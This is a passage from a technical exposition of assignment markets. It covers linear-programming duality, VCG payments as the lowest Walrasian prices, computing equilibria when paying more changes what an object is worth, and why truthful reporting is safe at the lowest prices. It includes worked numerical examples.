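Allowing fractional shares does not raise the maximum total value. If a solution contains fractional shares, a path can be traced through them, alternating between agents and objects, until it forms a loop or cannot be extended at either end. The shares along this loop or path can then be alternately raised and lowered by the same amount. The total value changes in proportion to that amount, so either this shift or its reverse does not lower the total. The shift can continue until a share reaches 0 or an agent or object reaches its limit,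 and repeating the process removes all the fractions. Núñez and Rafels report that Koopmans and Beckmann took this result from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann.

Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual has one unknown price *p*(*j*) for each object and one unknown gain *u*(*i*) for each agent. None may be negative, and they must satisfy

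*u*(*i*) + *p*(*j*) ≥ *v*(*i*, *j*) for every agent *i* and every object *j*.

The dual minimizes the sum of all gains and prices. In the three-agent example, agent 1's gain and the price of *a* must add up to at least 10, and agent 2's gain and the price of *b* must add up to at least 7. The sum of all gains and prices is therefore at least 17, the highest total value. It equals 17 only if the first pair adds up to exactly 10, the second to exactly 7, and agent 3 gains nothing. The remaining constraints then reduce to the inequalities that define this market's equilibrium prices, so the prices that solve the dual are exactly the equilibrium prices.

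The same holds in every market of this kind. At given prices, the smallest gain that the dual allows an agent is its best utility, so the dual minimises the sum of all best utilities and all prices. This sum is at least the total value of any assignment, because each agent's best utility is at least the value of what it receives minus the price, and unsold objects have nonnegative prices. The two are equal only if every agent receives something from its demand set and every unsold object has price zero, which are the two conditions for a Walrasian equilibrium.

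It follows that equilibrium assignments have the highest total value and that equilibrium prices are the solutions of the dual. Any equilibrium prices also form an equilibrium with any assignment of highest total value. Shapley and Shubik left sale prices out of their model, since a payment between a buyer and a seller does not change what the two gain together, and then recovered the prices from the solution of the dual.

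The step-by-step auction also solves the dual. In the three-agent example, the sum of best utilities and prices is 22 at (0, 0), and each of the five price rises lowers it by 1, ending at 17. Murota and Shioura give the general rule for whole-number values. Raising the prices of a set of objects by 1 adds 1 to the sum for each object in the set and subtracts 1 for each agent who wants only objects in the set. Other agents' best utilities don't change, because they have an equally good alternative outside the set. The sum therefore falls exactly when the set is overdemanded.

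### Choosing the lowest solution

Solving the dual may return any equilibrium price list, such as (8, 5) or (10, 7). To get the lowest, the seller can solve another linear program that minimizes the sum of the prices while keeping the sum of gains and prices at 17. This works because the lowest list has the lowest equilibrium price for every object, so every other equilibrium price list has a larger sum.

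Kern, Manthey and Uetz (2016), in *Note on VCG vs. Price Raising for Matching Markets*, instead lower the prices along the chains of indifference. Their method starts from (10, 7), where agent 1 holds *a* and no other agent would be content with it. It lowers the price of *a* to 8, where agent 2 becomes indifferent between *a* and *b*. It then lowers both prices together, keeping agent 2 indifferent, until agent 3 becomes indifferent between *b* and nothing at (5, 4). The chain now ends at an agent with nothing, so the prices can go no lower.

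An algorithm that is given the values can also make each of the ascending auction's price rises in a single step, by computing how far prices can rise before some agent's demand set changes. This is the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. In the example, it raises the price of *a* by 1, until agent 2 is indifferent, and then raises both prices by 4, until agent 3 is indifferent.

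The difference matters when the amounts are large. If we multiplied all the values in the example by 1,000 and kept a price step of 1, the step-by-step auction would need 5,000 rounds instead of five, while the Hungarian method would still need two rises. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015) points out that the running time of procedures with fixed small steps grows with the size of the values, and uses linear programming methods to avoid this, including in markets where buyers may want several objects. However, a direct calculation requires agents to report all their values, even for objects they will never get.

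### What each agent costs the others

The lowest price of an object can also be explained without market clearing, as the loss its buyer causes the other agents by taking it. Economists call this loss an opportunity cost. In the example, the best assignment without agent 1 would give *a* to agent 2 and *b* to agent 3, for a total value of 12. With agent 1 present, agent 2 gets *b* and agent 3 gets nothing, so their total is 7. The difference of 5 is the lowest equilibrium price of *a*. Without agent 2, agent 1 would get *a* and agent 3 would get *b*, for a total of 14. With agent 2 present, their total is 10, and the difference of 4 is the lowest equilibrium price of *b*.

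The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG mechanism, charges exactly these amounts. It collects the agents' values, picks an assignment with the highest total value and charges each agent the loss it causes to the others. Write *V* for the highest total value that all agents can reach together, and *V*(without *i*) for the highest total when agent *i* is absent. If agent *i* receives an object worth *v* to it, the others get *V* − *v*, so

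payment of agent *i* = *V*(without *i*) − (*V* − *v*),

gain of agent *i* = *v* − payment = *V* − *V*(without *i*).

An agent's gain is therefore the amount by which its presence raises the total, called its marginal contribution.

| | Others' total without the agent | Others' total with the agent | Payment | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 17 − 12 = 5 |
| Agent 2 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 17 − 14 = 3 |
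| Agent 3 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 − 17 = 0 |

If several assignments have the highest total value, an agent's payment can depend on which one the mechanism picks, as Lahaie and Lubin note. The agent's gain is the same whichever one is picked, because the formula for the gain does not refer to the assignment.

Leonard proved in 1983 that the VCG payments are the minimum equilibrium prices in every assignment market with quasilinear preferences. Kern and colleagues give a short proof using the chain of indifference. Suppose a winner, say agent 1 in the example, leaves the market and the lowest prices stay the same. Agent 2 is just as happy with *a* as with its own object, *b*, so it can move to *a*. Agent 3 is just as happy with *b*, so it can take *b*. Each remaining agent still holds something from its demand set, and every object is sold, so the same prices clear the smaller market. In any market,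 the chain from the removed winner to an agent with nothing allows the same moves.

In an equilibrium, the highest total value equals the sum of all gains and all prices. The prices and the remaining agents' gains are the same in both markets, so the two totals differ by exactly the removed agent's gain. At (5, 4) the total is 5 + 3 + 0 + 9 = 17 with all agents and 3 + 0 + 9 = 12 without agent 1. A winner's gain at the lowest prices is therefore *V* − *V*(without *i*), the same as under the VCG mechanism, so the payments are also equal. An agent who receives nothing gains nothing in either case, and the market clears at the same prices without that agent.

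The proof would fail at higher equilibrium prices because the chain may break there. At (7, 5), agent 2 strictly prefers *b* to *a*, so if agent 1 left, nobody would want *a* at 7. The proof also assumes that each object has a fixed worth in money to each agent. With income effects, the VCG formula no longer gives the lowest equilibrium prices.

Kern and colleagues wrote their note in response to an argument in the textbook *Networks, Crowds and Markets*. David Easley and Jon Kleinberg recommend the VCG mechanism there for selling advertising slots next to search results, arguing that a search engine could compute market-clearing prices only if it knew the bidders' true valuations. Lecture notes based on the book repeated this argument, which suggested that bidders would have a reason to lie to a seller who charges market-clearing prices. The equality shows that they have no such reason if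 the seller charges the lowest market-clearing prices, because the outcome is the same as under the VCG mechanism. Zhou and Serizawa report that Facebook sells advertising slots by the sealed-bid version.

Computing the VCG payments directly takes one optimisation with all the agents and another without each agent in turn, which makes 1,001 for a market with 1,000 agents. Because the payments equal the lowest prices, the seller can instead read them all off a single price list. The equality also provides a check on a computed list. If the price of an object differs from the loss its holder imposes on the others, the list is not the lowest.

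### The value of one more copy

An object's lowest price also equals the amount by which a second copy of it would raise the highest total value. With two copies of *a*, agents 1 and 2 would each get one and agent 3 would get *b*, for a total of 22, which is 5 more than 17. With two copies of *b*, the total would be 21, which is 4 more.

To see why, suppose we add a second copy of *a* and keep the lowest prices unchanged. Agent 2 can take the copy, and agent 3 can take the *b* that agent 2 gives up. Every agent's gain is the same as before and both copies are sold, so the prices still clear the market. The highest total value is the sum of the gains and the prices, so it has risen by the price of *a*. The same argument works for any object, with agents moving along the chain that starts with it. This method takes one optimisation per object and one for the original market, which saves work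 when there are few objects and many agents.

A second copy of an object also shows why its equilibrium price can't be lower. At any equilibrium prices, adding a copy at the object's price leaves every agent's best utility unchanged, so the sum of all utilities and prices rises by exactly that price. The new sum must be at least the highest total value in the enlarged market, so the price must be at least the amount the copy adds to the highest total value.

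An object's equilibrium price is at most the amount by which the highest total value falls when the object is removed. With the other prices unchanged, removing an object cannot raise any agent's best utility, so the sum of utilities and prices falls by at least the object's price. The remaining sum must still be at least the highest total value of the smaller market. Without *a*, the highest total is 7, with *b* going to agent 2, a loss of 10. Without *b*, the highest total is 10, with *a* going to agent 1, a loss of 7. The highest equilibrium prices are (10, 7), so both prices reach their limits.

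In *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, Gul and Stacchetti (1999) proved that the lowest and highest prices always reach these limits. Their result also covers buyers who want several objects, as long as a rise in the price of one object never makes a buyer give up another whose price has not changed.

At the highest prices, each object's price thus equals its marginal contribution, while at the lowest prices each agent's payoff equals the agent's marginal contribution. The two cannot both hold in the example, because the agents' marginal contributions add up to 8 and the objects' to 17, and there is only 17 to share. The two price lists differ because a second copy of an object adds less than the first. Shapley and Shubik cite a general theorem of this kind, which Shapley proved in 1962, that adding a participant to one side of the market never raises the marginal contribution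 of the others on that side and never lowers that of anyone on the opposite side.

More competition can close the gap between the lowest and highest equilibrium prices. Suppose a fourth agent who values (*a*, *b*) at (10, 7) joins the market. The highest total value is still 17, but a second copy of *a* would now add 10 and a second copy of *b* would add 7, because another agent values each item as much as its current holder does. The lowest equilibrium prices rise to (10, 7), which are also the highest, and no agent gains from the sale.

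## Computing the lowest prices when paying more changes what an object is worth

With quasilinear preferences, a seller can compute the lowest equilibrium prices from a short list of values for each agent, but no such list exists when there are income effects. The VCG formula can then give the wrong prices, and an auction with fixed price steps can end far from the correct ones.

### Where income effects come from

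Loans are the most familiar source of this effect. Suppose agent *i* values object *a* at 10 and object *b* at 6, has 4 in cash, and repays 2 for every 1 borrowed. An object priced at 3 costs agent *i* 3, but one priced at 5 costs 6, because agent *i* must borrow 1 and repay 2.

Income effects also arise without loans if a buyer needs money after the sale. Suppose a phone company has 10 to spend on a licence and a network, and each unit of money it puts into the network earns 2 under licence *a* and 1.5 under licence *b*. If *b* is free, the company earns 15 with it and would pay up to 2.5 for *a* instead. If *b* costs 2, the company earns 12 with it and would pay up to 4 for *a*. The premium it would pay for *a* over *b* therefore falls from 2.5 to 2.

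In online advertising, the cause can be that the advertiser and the search engine expect different click rates. An advertiser who pays per click may expect 10 per cent of viewers to click on an advertisement in the top slot, while the search engine expects 5 per cent. To earn an average of 1 per display, the search engine charges 20 per click, which the advertiser expects to cost 2 per display. If they agree on the click rate for the lower slot, a price of 1 there costs the advertiser 1, so raising both prices equally makes the top slot less attractive relative to the lower one. Alaei, Jain and Malekian (2010), in *Competitive Equilibria in Two Sided Matching Markets with Non-transferable Utilities*, treat this case as an assignment market with income effects. Transaction taxes, which Zhou and Serizawa mention, have the same effect if the rate differs between objects or rises with the price.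 A single flat rate only rescales the agents' values.

The methods below assume that agents can always pay a little more, even if doing so makes them much worse off. This excludes strict budgets, under which a market may have no lowest equilibrium prices.

### Valuations relative to a bundle

An agent's valuation of object *y* relative to bundle *z*, written *V*(*y*; *z*), is the payment that makes getting *y* at that payment as good as *z* for the agent. Zhou and Serizawa call it the indifference price. With classical preferences, this payment always exists because some payment makes up for any difference between objects, and it is unique because an agent always prefers to pay less.

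If we list the payments that make every object, and "nothing", equally good for an agent, we get an indifference vector. These are four of agent *i*'s vectors, where a negative payment is money received:

| Utility | Payment for *a* | Payment for *b* | Payment for nothing | Premium for *a* over *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | −6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

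For example, the valuation of *a* relative to "*b* for 2" is 5. If agent *i* buys *b* for 2, it pays from its cash and has a utility of 4. If it buys *a* for 5, it has to borrow 1 and repay 2, so it pays 6 in total and also has a utility of 4.

Morimoto and Serizawa draw such vectors with one horizontal line for each object and one for "nothing". The distance along a line is the payment, and a curve joins the points that the agent finds equally good. Curves further to the right are worse for the agent. If preferences are quasilinear, every curve is a copy of the others shifted sideways, so a single curve is enough to describe the agent. Agent *i*'s curves change shape, since between the curves for utility 6 and utility 2 the point on *b*'s line moves 4 to the right and the point on *a*'s line moves only 2. In general, a full description of an agent needs a curve for every level of utility,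 which no finite list of bids can supply.

### Willingness to pay in the VCG formula

The VCG formula uses one number for each agent and object. The natural candidate is the valuation relative to "nothing for 0", the most the agent would pay for the object rather than get nothing. For agent *i*, these numbers are (7, 5). Morimoto and Serizawa call the resulting mechanism the generalised Vickrey rule.

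In some markets, valuations relative to "nothing for 0" give the lowest equilibrium prices. If there is one object, the agent with the highest valuation gets it and pays the second-highest. If there are *m* objects that all agents regard as identical, the *m* agents with the highest valuations get one each, and all pay the next-highest valuation. Morimoto and Serizawa also describe a market with two different objects in which one agent makes the highest offer for *a*, another makes the highest for *b*, and a third makes the second-highest for both. The third agent's offers are the lowest equilibrium prices. These valuations are the right ones because, in each case, the agent who sets the price gets nothing and pays nothing.

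The formula can fail when a winner chooses between objects. Let agents *j* and *k* have quasilinear values of (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). With (7, 5) for agent *i*, the highest total is 9, with *b* going to agent *i* and *a* to agent *j*. Giving *a* to agent *i* and *b* to agent *k* yields only 8.5. The others could get 5.5 without agent *i* but get 4 with agent *i* present, so agent *i* pays 1.5 for *b* and gains 4.5.

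Agent *i* can do better by lying. If it claims it would pay up to 12 for *a*, the total is highest, at 13.5, when agent *i* gets *a* and agent *k* gets *b*. Agent *i* then pays 5.5 − 1.5 = 4, which it has in cash, and gains 6. Any claim above 7.5 has the same effect.

The formula gives the wrong result because it uses a premium of 2 for agent *i* to get *a* rather than *b*. This is the agent's premium when it pays so much that it has to borrow for either object. At the prices in this market, it can pay in cash, and its premium is 4.

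The truthful outcome is also inefficient. Agent *j* pays 3.5 for *a*, and the seller earns 5 in total. If instead agent *i* got *a* for 4.75, agent *k* got *b* for 1.5, and the seller paid agent *j* 0.5 to take neither object, all three agents would be as well off as before and the seller would earn 5.75.

Using the object's full worth of 10 and 6 does not solve the problem. If *a* were the only object and agent *j* valued it at 8, the formula would assign *a* to agent *i* at a price of 8. With the loan, this would cost agent *i* 12, 2 more than the object is worth to it.

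The minimum equilibrium prices in this market are (4, 0.5). At these prices agent *i* wants only *a*, agent *k* wants only *b*, and agent *j* is indifferent between *a*, *b* and nothing. Agent *i* therefore gets *a* for 4 without having to lie.

Morimoto and Serizawa found the same two failures in their market where agent 1 would pay up to 9 for *a* or 10 for *b*. The formula gives agent 1 object *b* for 5. If agent 1 instead reports quasilinear values of (8, 5), it gets *a* for 6, which it prefers to *b* for 5.

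### Raising prices until the market clears

An ascending auction does not need a fixed value for each object, because agents report only what they want at the current prices. Morimoto and Serizawa study a version in which prices rise continuously. At every moment, the price of each object in a minimal overdemanded set rises at some speed above a fixed minimum, and the other prices do not change. The two prove that the auction reaches the lowest equilibrium prices in finite time, even with income effects.

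A minimal overdemanded set never contains an object already at its lowest equilibrium price. The proof uses only the fact that agents prefer to pay less, so it holds with income effects too. An object's price also cannot jump past its lowest equilibrium price if it rises continuously.

But the result assumes that prices can follow a continuous path, and Zhou and Serizawa point out that for some preferences no such path may exist. Suppose two agents both have agent *i*'s preferences and a third has quasilinear values of (0.5, 3). The price of *a* rises alone until prices reach (4, 0), where the first two agents are indifferent between the objects and the third wants *b*. The two objects together are then overdemanded. If both prices rise at the same speed, the two borrowers immediately prefer *b*, because each extra 1 on *a* costs them 2. The price of *b* should then rise alone, but that immediately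 makes them indifferent again, so no continuous path obeys both rules. The auctioneer could avoid this by raising *b* exactly twice as fast as *a*, but would have to know the terms of the loans.

Small steps avoid the problem here. With a step of 0.1, the prices go from (4, 0) to (4.1, 0.1), then to (4.1, 0.2), and continue in this zigzag until they reach the lowest equilibrium prices, (5.5, 3).

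How small the steps must be depends on the preferences. Zhou and Serizawa give an example with three agents, whom we can call *x*, *y* and *z*, and these utilities:

| | Utility from *a* at price *p* | Utility from *b* at price *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent *x* | −1 − *p* | 6.1 − *q* |
| Agent *y* | 5.8 − *p* | 84.5 − 13*q* |
| Agent *z* | 5.85 − *p* | 41.7 − 6*q* |

The lowest equilibrium prices are 0.6 for *a* and 6.1 for *b*, with *a* going to agent *z* and *b* to agent *y*. In an auction with a step of 1, the price of *b* rises to 6, where agents *x* and *y* still want it, and then to 7. The increase from 6 to 7 lowers agent *y*'s utility by 13, so *y* switches to *a*, which agent *z* also wants. The price of *a* then rises to 6, where both drop out, and the auction ends with nothing sold. In the auction where agents queue to bid, the final prices are 5 for *a* and 6 for *b*. With quasilinear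 preferences, each final price in that auction would be within 2 of its lowest equilibrium level, but here the price of *a* is 4.4 too high.

A step of 0.1 would lead to exactly (0.6, 6.1) in this market. However, Zhou and Serizawa showed that for any given step, some preferences lead to final prices arbitrarily far from the lowest equilibrium prices. An auctioneer who does not know how steeply the agents' utility falls as they pay more cannot tell in advance whether a step is small enough.

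An auctioneer could also raise prices straight to the next point where a demand set changes, as the Hungarian method does. With quasilinear preferences, this takes only about as many jumps as there are agents and objects. Alaei and colleagues constructed a market with four buyers and three goods in which it takes infinitely many jumps, because one buyer's ranking of the goods switches back and forth faster and faster as prices approach a certain level. A continuous auction would pass through all these changes in finite time, but a procedure that handles them one by one never finishes. They call their example contrived. Strict budgets do not cause this problem, since each buyer reaches its limit at most once per good and never wants that good again.

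### Solving smaller markets first

Alaei and colleagues also found a method that does not raise prices at all. It uses two rules:

1. To find an agent's utility at the lowest equilibrium prices, remove the agent, find the highest equilibrium prices of the remaining market, and let the agent choose what it likes best at those prices.
2. To find an object's price at the highest equilibrium, remove the object and find every agent's utility at the lowest equilibrium prices of the remaining market. Then ask each agent what payment for the object would leave it with that utility. The price is the highest answer, or zero if all the answers are negative.

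Each rule leads to a market with one fewer agent or object, so applying the rules repeatedly eventually leads to markets that are trivial to solve.

In the market with agents *i*, *j* and *k*, start by removing agent *j*. To find the highest price of *a* in the remaining market, remove *a* as well. Agent *i* then wins *b* for 1.5 and has a utility of 4.5. It would be just as well off with *a* for 4.75, and agent *k* would pay at most 0.5, so the highest price of *a* is 4.75. If we remove *b* instead, agent *i* wins *a* for 0.5 and would need to be paid to take *b*, while agent *k* would pay 1.5. The highest price of *b* is therefore 1.5. The same steps for each agent give:

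| Agent removed | Highest prices without that agent | The agent's choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* | (4, 1.5) | *a* for 4 | 6 |
| *j* | (4.75, 1.5) | nothing | 0 |
| *k* | (4.25, 0.5) | *b* for 0.5 | 1 |

The last column contains the agents' utilities at the lowest equilibrium prices. Each object's price is the most that any agent could pay for it while keeping its utility, so the price of *a* is 4 and the price of *b* is 0.5.

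To see why the first rule holds, consider the highest equilibrium prices of the market without agent *i*. If one object is removed at these prices, the other agents can reallocate the rest so that each is as well off as before. Agent *i* can therefore enter and take its favourite object, and the prices still clear the market. Agent *i* does at least as well at the lowest equilibrium prices of the full market.

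Suppose agent *i* holds object *a* at the lowest equilibrium prices. Without *i* and *a*, the current prices of the other objects still clear the market, so the lowest equilibrium prices of this smaller market are no higher. The remaining agents are then at least as well off as they are now, so they would offer no more for *a* than they would now, which is at most its current price. By the second rule, their best offer is the price of *a* in the market without agent *i*, so agent *i* could buy *a* there for no more than it pays now.

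At the lowest equilibrium prices, each winner therefore pays the most that anyone else would pay for its object without becoming worse off. This resembles a VCG payment, but the others' valuations are relative to the bundles they actually hold.

### Adding objects one at a time

The number of smaller markets grows quickly, so Zhou and Serizawa designed the Serial Vickrey mechanism, which forms smaller markets by removing only objects. It starts with one object and adds the others one by one, each time using the lowest equilibrium for the current objects to find the lowest equilibrium with one more. The seller asks agents only for indifference prices.

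In the market with agents *x*, *y* and *z*, the seller first offers only *a*. The agents would pay at most −1, 5.8 and 5.85 respectively, so agent *z* gets *a* for 5.8. The seller then adds *b* and asks each agent the most it would pay for *b* given its current bundle. Agent *x* would pay 6.1, *y* 6.5 and *z* 6.94, so agent *z* takes *b* for 6.5 and passes *a* on to agent *y*, who pays 5.8.

The prices (5.8, 6.5) clear the market, but no chain of indifference connects either object to agent *x*, who has nothing, so they are not the lowest. Agent *x*'s offers set a floor of (0, 6.1). Starting from the floor, the seller tries out both ways of assigning the two objects to agents *y* and *z*. In each round, it raises the price of each object to the most that the other agent would pay for it, given what that agent has:

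| | *y* holds *a*, *z* holds *b* | *y* holds *b*, *z* holds *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | (0, 6.1) | (0, 6.1) |
| After round 1 | (0.75, 6.1) | (0.6, 6.1) |
| After round 2 | (0.75, 6.11) | (0.6, 6.1) |

Zhou and Serizawa proved that, in this case, an assignment belongs to the lowest equilibrium exactly when the prices do not change in round 2. Agent *y* must therefore get *b*, although it held *a* at the higher prices. This could not happen with quasilinear preferences, where any equilibrium assignment is compatible with any equilibrium prices.

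The number of assignments to try can grow with the factorial of the number of objects, but it does not depend on the number of agents. According to Zhou and Serizawa's formulas, a market with 20 agents and 5 objects leads to at most 157 smaller markets, compared with about 14 million for the method of Alaei and colleagues. Many of the 14 million are repeats, reached by removing the same agents and objects in a different order, so a program that stored its results would have to solve fewer than 200,000.

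### How many questions are enough

Aziz's *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (November 2026) gave a much better bound on the number of questions needed to divide something like a plot of land so that nobody prefers another person's share. A key step is to trim several pieces, cutting off as little as possible, so that each agent can have a different piece without envy. If the price of a piece is the length cut off it, the least trimming corresponds to the lowest equilibrium prices.

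One corollary applies the method directly to assignment markets. Its assumptions are:

1. There is at least one buyer and one item. Each buyer has an outside option with a fixed utility, and each item has a reserve price that is the same for all buyers.
2. From the reserve price upwards, each buyer's utility from each item is continuous and strictly decreasing in the price.
3. At some finite price, this utility falls strictly below that of the outside option.
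4. The algorithm can ask for a buyer's utility from an item at a given price, or for the price at which the item gives a stated utility within the range that the buyer can get from it. The answers are exact.

An equilibrium here gives every buyer its favourite choice, including the outside option, and leaves each unsold item at its reserve price. If the reserves are zero and the outside option is "nothing for 0", classical preferences meet the assumptions about utility. Strict budgets do not, because they make utility jump. Under these assumptions, for *b* buyers and *m* items, the algorithm finds the lowest equilibrium prices and a matching assignment with

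O((*b* + *m*)⁵ log(2(*b* + *m*))) questions.

The number of questions is therefore at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The equilibrium also gives every buyer at least as much utility as any other equilibrium. Two questions are enough to find a valuation relative to a bundle. Agent *i* gets utility 4.5 from *a* at a price of 4.75, and the same utility from *b* at a price of 1.5.

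The algorithm relies on the fact that the prices are easy to find once we know who gets what. We start with every price at zero and calculate each agent's gain from its assigned object. We then set each object's price to the most any agent could pay for that object and still gain as much as it does now, recalculate the gains, and repeat. In the market with agents *i*, *j* and *k*, if *i* gets *a* and *k* gets *b*, the initial gains are 10, 0 and 1.5. Agent *j* would pay up to 4 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so the prices rise to (4, 0.5) and stay there. If we wrongly assign *b* to *i* and *a* to *j*, agent *i*'s estimated gain falls to 4.5, below its true gain of 6.

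Since the right assignment is unknown, Aziz runs this calculation for all possible assignments at once. Rounding the estimates up to a few shared values lets the same questions serve every assignment. After enough rounds, the median estimate for each agent is no higher than the agent's true gain. A matching test then confirms the medians are correct or identifies an agent whose median is too low. A correct assignment never gives an estimate below the true gain, so the algorithm can discard the assignments whose estimate for that agent is at or below the median, and these make up at least half of the total. Even with a factorial number of assignments, repeated halving leaves only one after relatively few rounds of questions.

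The corollary limits the number of questions but not the calculation. The direct version of the algorithm still goes through all the assignments, which takes (*b* + *m*)! operations times a polynomial in *b* + *m*. With 20 buyers and 5 objects, the factorial alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁵. The methods that solve smaller markets or add objects one at a time need far less calculation here.

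## Why truthful reporting is safe at the lowest prices and not at higher ones

Every method of finding the lowest equilibrium prices relies on agents' reports, whether they submit values or answer questions. If an agent could lower its own price with a false report, the mechanism would find equilibrium prices for the false values instead of the true ones. At the lowest equilibrium prices, no agent can gain this way, and the proof needs little more than the counting test used to check proposed prices.

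### Counting the holders of the cheaper objects

Let *p* be the lowest equilibrium prices for the agents' true preferences. Suppose that one agent, the liar, misreports while everyone else is honest, that the mechanism then charges prices *q*, and that the liar truly prefers its new bundle to its benchmark bundle.

1. The liar must now hold an object that costs less at *q* than at *p*, because its benchmark bundle was at least as good as anything available at *p*. Let *S* be the set of all objects that are cheaper at *q*.
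2. At *p*, the agents who wanted something in *S* outnumbered the objects in *S*. Otherwise *S* would have been weakly underdemanded, which cannot happen at the lowest equilibrium prices. (All prices in *S* were above zero at *p*, since they are lower at *q*.)
3. At *q*, the honest agents among them want only objects in *S*, because what they wanted there has become cheaper and nothing outside *S* has.
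4. The mechanism gives each honest agent something from its demand set, so all these honest agents hold objects in *S*. So does the liar, whether or not step 2 counted it. More agents therefore hold objects in *S* than there are objects, which is impossible.

The argument uses only the preference for paying less and the counting condition, which Morimoto and Serizawa proved for preferences with income effects. It doesn't require adding up values or comparing one agent's gain with another's. The prices *q* can be any equilibrium prices for the false report, not just the lowest, as Demange and Gale showed in their version of the theorem.

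In the three-agent example, agent 1 would like to pay less than 5 for *a*. But the chain of indifference through agents 2 and 3 keeps the price at 5, and no report by agent 1 can change their preferences.

With quasilinear preferences, an agent's price at the lowest equilibrium is the loss it causes the others. Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor (2017), in *On the Manipulability of Competitive Equilibrium Rules in Many-to-Many Buyer-Seller Markets*, point out that this amount does not depend on the agent's own values, so the agent's report affects only which object it gets. Agent 2 in effect faces a fixed menu of *a* for 8, *b* for 4 or nothing for 0, and a truthful report selects the best item on it. Agent 2 could not get *a* at its price of 5 in the list (5, 4), because if it claimed to want only *a*, it would have to outbid agent 1 and pay 8.

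The menu also exists when there are income effects. Its prices are the highest equilibrium prices in the market without the agent, so the agent's own report cannot change them. Alaei and colleagues used these prices in their rule for computing utilities.

An agent that knows its own preferences therefore doesn't need to know its competitors' preferences. Suppose instead that two oil companies bid for the same field, each relying on its own survey. Each company's estimate would change if it saw the other's survey, and the winner is likely to be the company whose survey was too optimistic. A company that reports its survey estimate as its value may then pay more than the field is worth. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that each agent's ranking of bundles doesn't depend on what others know.

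### Groups, favours and bribes

The same counting argument applies to a group of buyers who misreport. If every member of the group gains, each must hold an object in *S*. The honest buyers who wanted something in *S* at the true prices now hold objects in it too, so *S* again has too many holders. Demange and Gale proved that no group of buyers can misreport so that all its members gain, a property called group strategy-proofness.

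However, a group can misreport so that some members gain and the others lose nothing. If agent 3 claims that both objects are worthless to it, the lowest equilibrium prices fall from (5, 4) to (1, 0). Agents 1 and 2 each save 4, while agent 3 has no object and pays nothing, as before. The count no longer rules this out because agent 3 truly wants *b* at the new price but does not report wanting it.

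Agent 3 has no reason to do this favour unless the others pay for it. Agents 1 and 2 could each pay 1 to agent 3 and still be 3 better off, while the seller's revenue would drop from 9 to 1. Demange and Gale therefore assume that buyers cannot pay one another. Their single-object example is a highest bidder who bribes the second-highest bidder to bid low.

Reserve prices limit how far a false report can lower prices. With a floor of 3 on each object, agent 3's false report would lower the prices only to (4, 3), so agents 1 and 2 would save 1 each. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa (2025), in *A general characterization of the minimum price Walrasian rule with reserve prices*, give this limit as one reason to study reserves. Truthful reporting remains safe for each agent when the seller charges the lowest equilibrium prices that respect fixed floors, although an object may then go unsold.

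### Lying at the highest prices

Suppose the seller charges the highest equilibrium prices instead. If all three agents report truthfully, the prices are (10, 7), and agents 1 and 2 gain nothing. Now let agent 1 report (6, 2) instead of (10, 6). The best assignment according to the reports still gives *a* to agent 1 and *b* to agent 2, with a total value of 13, compared with 12 for the next best. But agent 1 now appears unwilling to pay more than 6 for *a*, so the price of *a* falls to 6. The price of *b* falls to 5, because at any higher price agent 2 would rather have *a*. Agent 1 now pays 6 instead of 10, which raises its utility from 0 to 4.

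The counting argument fails at step 2. At (10, 7), only agents 1 and 2 want either object, so no third agent's demand keeps the prices from falling.

Agent 1 can get closer to the lowest price by reporting (5.01, 0). It then pays at most 5.01 for *a* under any mechanism that charges equilibrium prices. It cannot do better than its benchmark bundle, because the proof holds for any equilibrium *q* of the reported market. An agent lying on its own can therefore gain at most the difference between its utility at the lowest prices and its utility when it tells the truth, and a lie like this one can bring the gain as close to that limit as the agent likes. The table includes a mechanism that charges the average of the lowest and highest equilibrium prices.

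| Prices after truthful reports | Agent 1's utility | Limit on agent 1's gain | Agent 2's utility | Limit on agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (5, 4) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (7.5, 5.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest (10, 7) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

If agent 2 also lies and reports (0, 4.01), the highest equilibrium prices for the two false reports are (5.01, 4.01). The seller receives 9.02 instead of 17. It would have earned almost as much by charging the lowest prices.

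These lies require knowledge that a truthful agent doesn't need. If agent 1 guesses slightly wrong and reports 4.90 for *a*, it gets nothing. Agent 2 gets *a* and agent 3 gets *b*, for a total true value of 12 instead of 17. A seller who charges high equilibrium prices therefore risks a worse assignment and less revenue than it expected from the reports.

The incentive to lie is also easy to notice, especially with one object. The highest equilibrium price is then the winner's reported value, so a truthful agent never gains, while an agent who underreports sometimes does. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) discusses Troyan and Morrill's standard for such cases, non-obvious manipulability. A lie is obvious if its best possible result beats the truth's best, or its worst possible result beats the truth's worst. Troyan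 and Morrill showed that sales of identical objects fail this standard when winners pay their own bids, but meet it when the price is uniform, even if agents want several objects.

### Every other equilibrium mechanism

Agent 1's lie is an example of a general result. Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor proved that under any mechanism that charges equilibrium prices, every agent who is worse off than at the lowest equilibrium prices can gain by misreporting. Their theorem assumes quasilinear preferences and strengthens a 1998 result by Miyake. Robles, Núñez and Robles (2024), in *Monotonic transformation of preferences and Walrasian equilibrium in allocation problems*, allow income effects and ask whether simple lies are enough.

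Suppose an agent would get object *x* at the lowest equilibrium prices but is worse off under the mechanism's actual prices. It pretends to want only *x*, and to be willing to pay slightly more for it than the lowest price. The lie works in three steps:

1. The lowest prices still clear the market, because the liar still wants *x* there and the others' preferences are the same. According to its report, the liar gains a little at these prices.
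2. The liar therefore gets *x* in every equilibrium of the reported market. By the counting argument that established a lowest price list, an agent who is better off in one equilibrium than in another holds an object with a positive price in the worse one. The only object for which the liar appears willing to pay is *x*.
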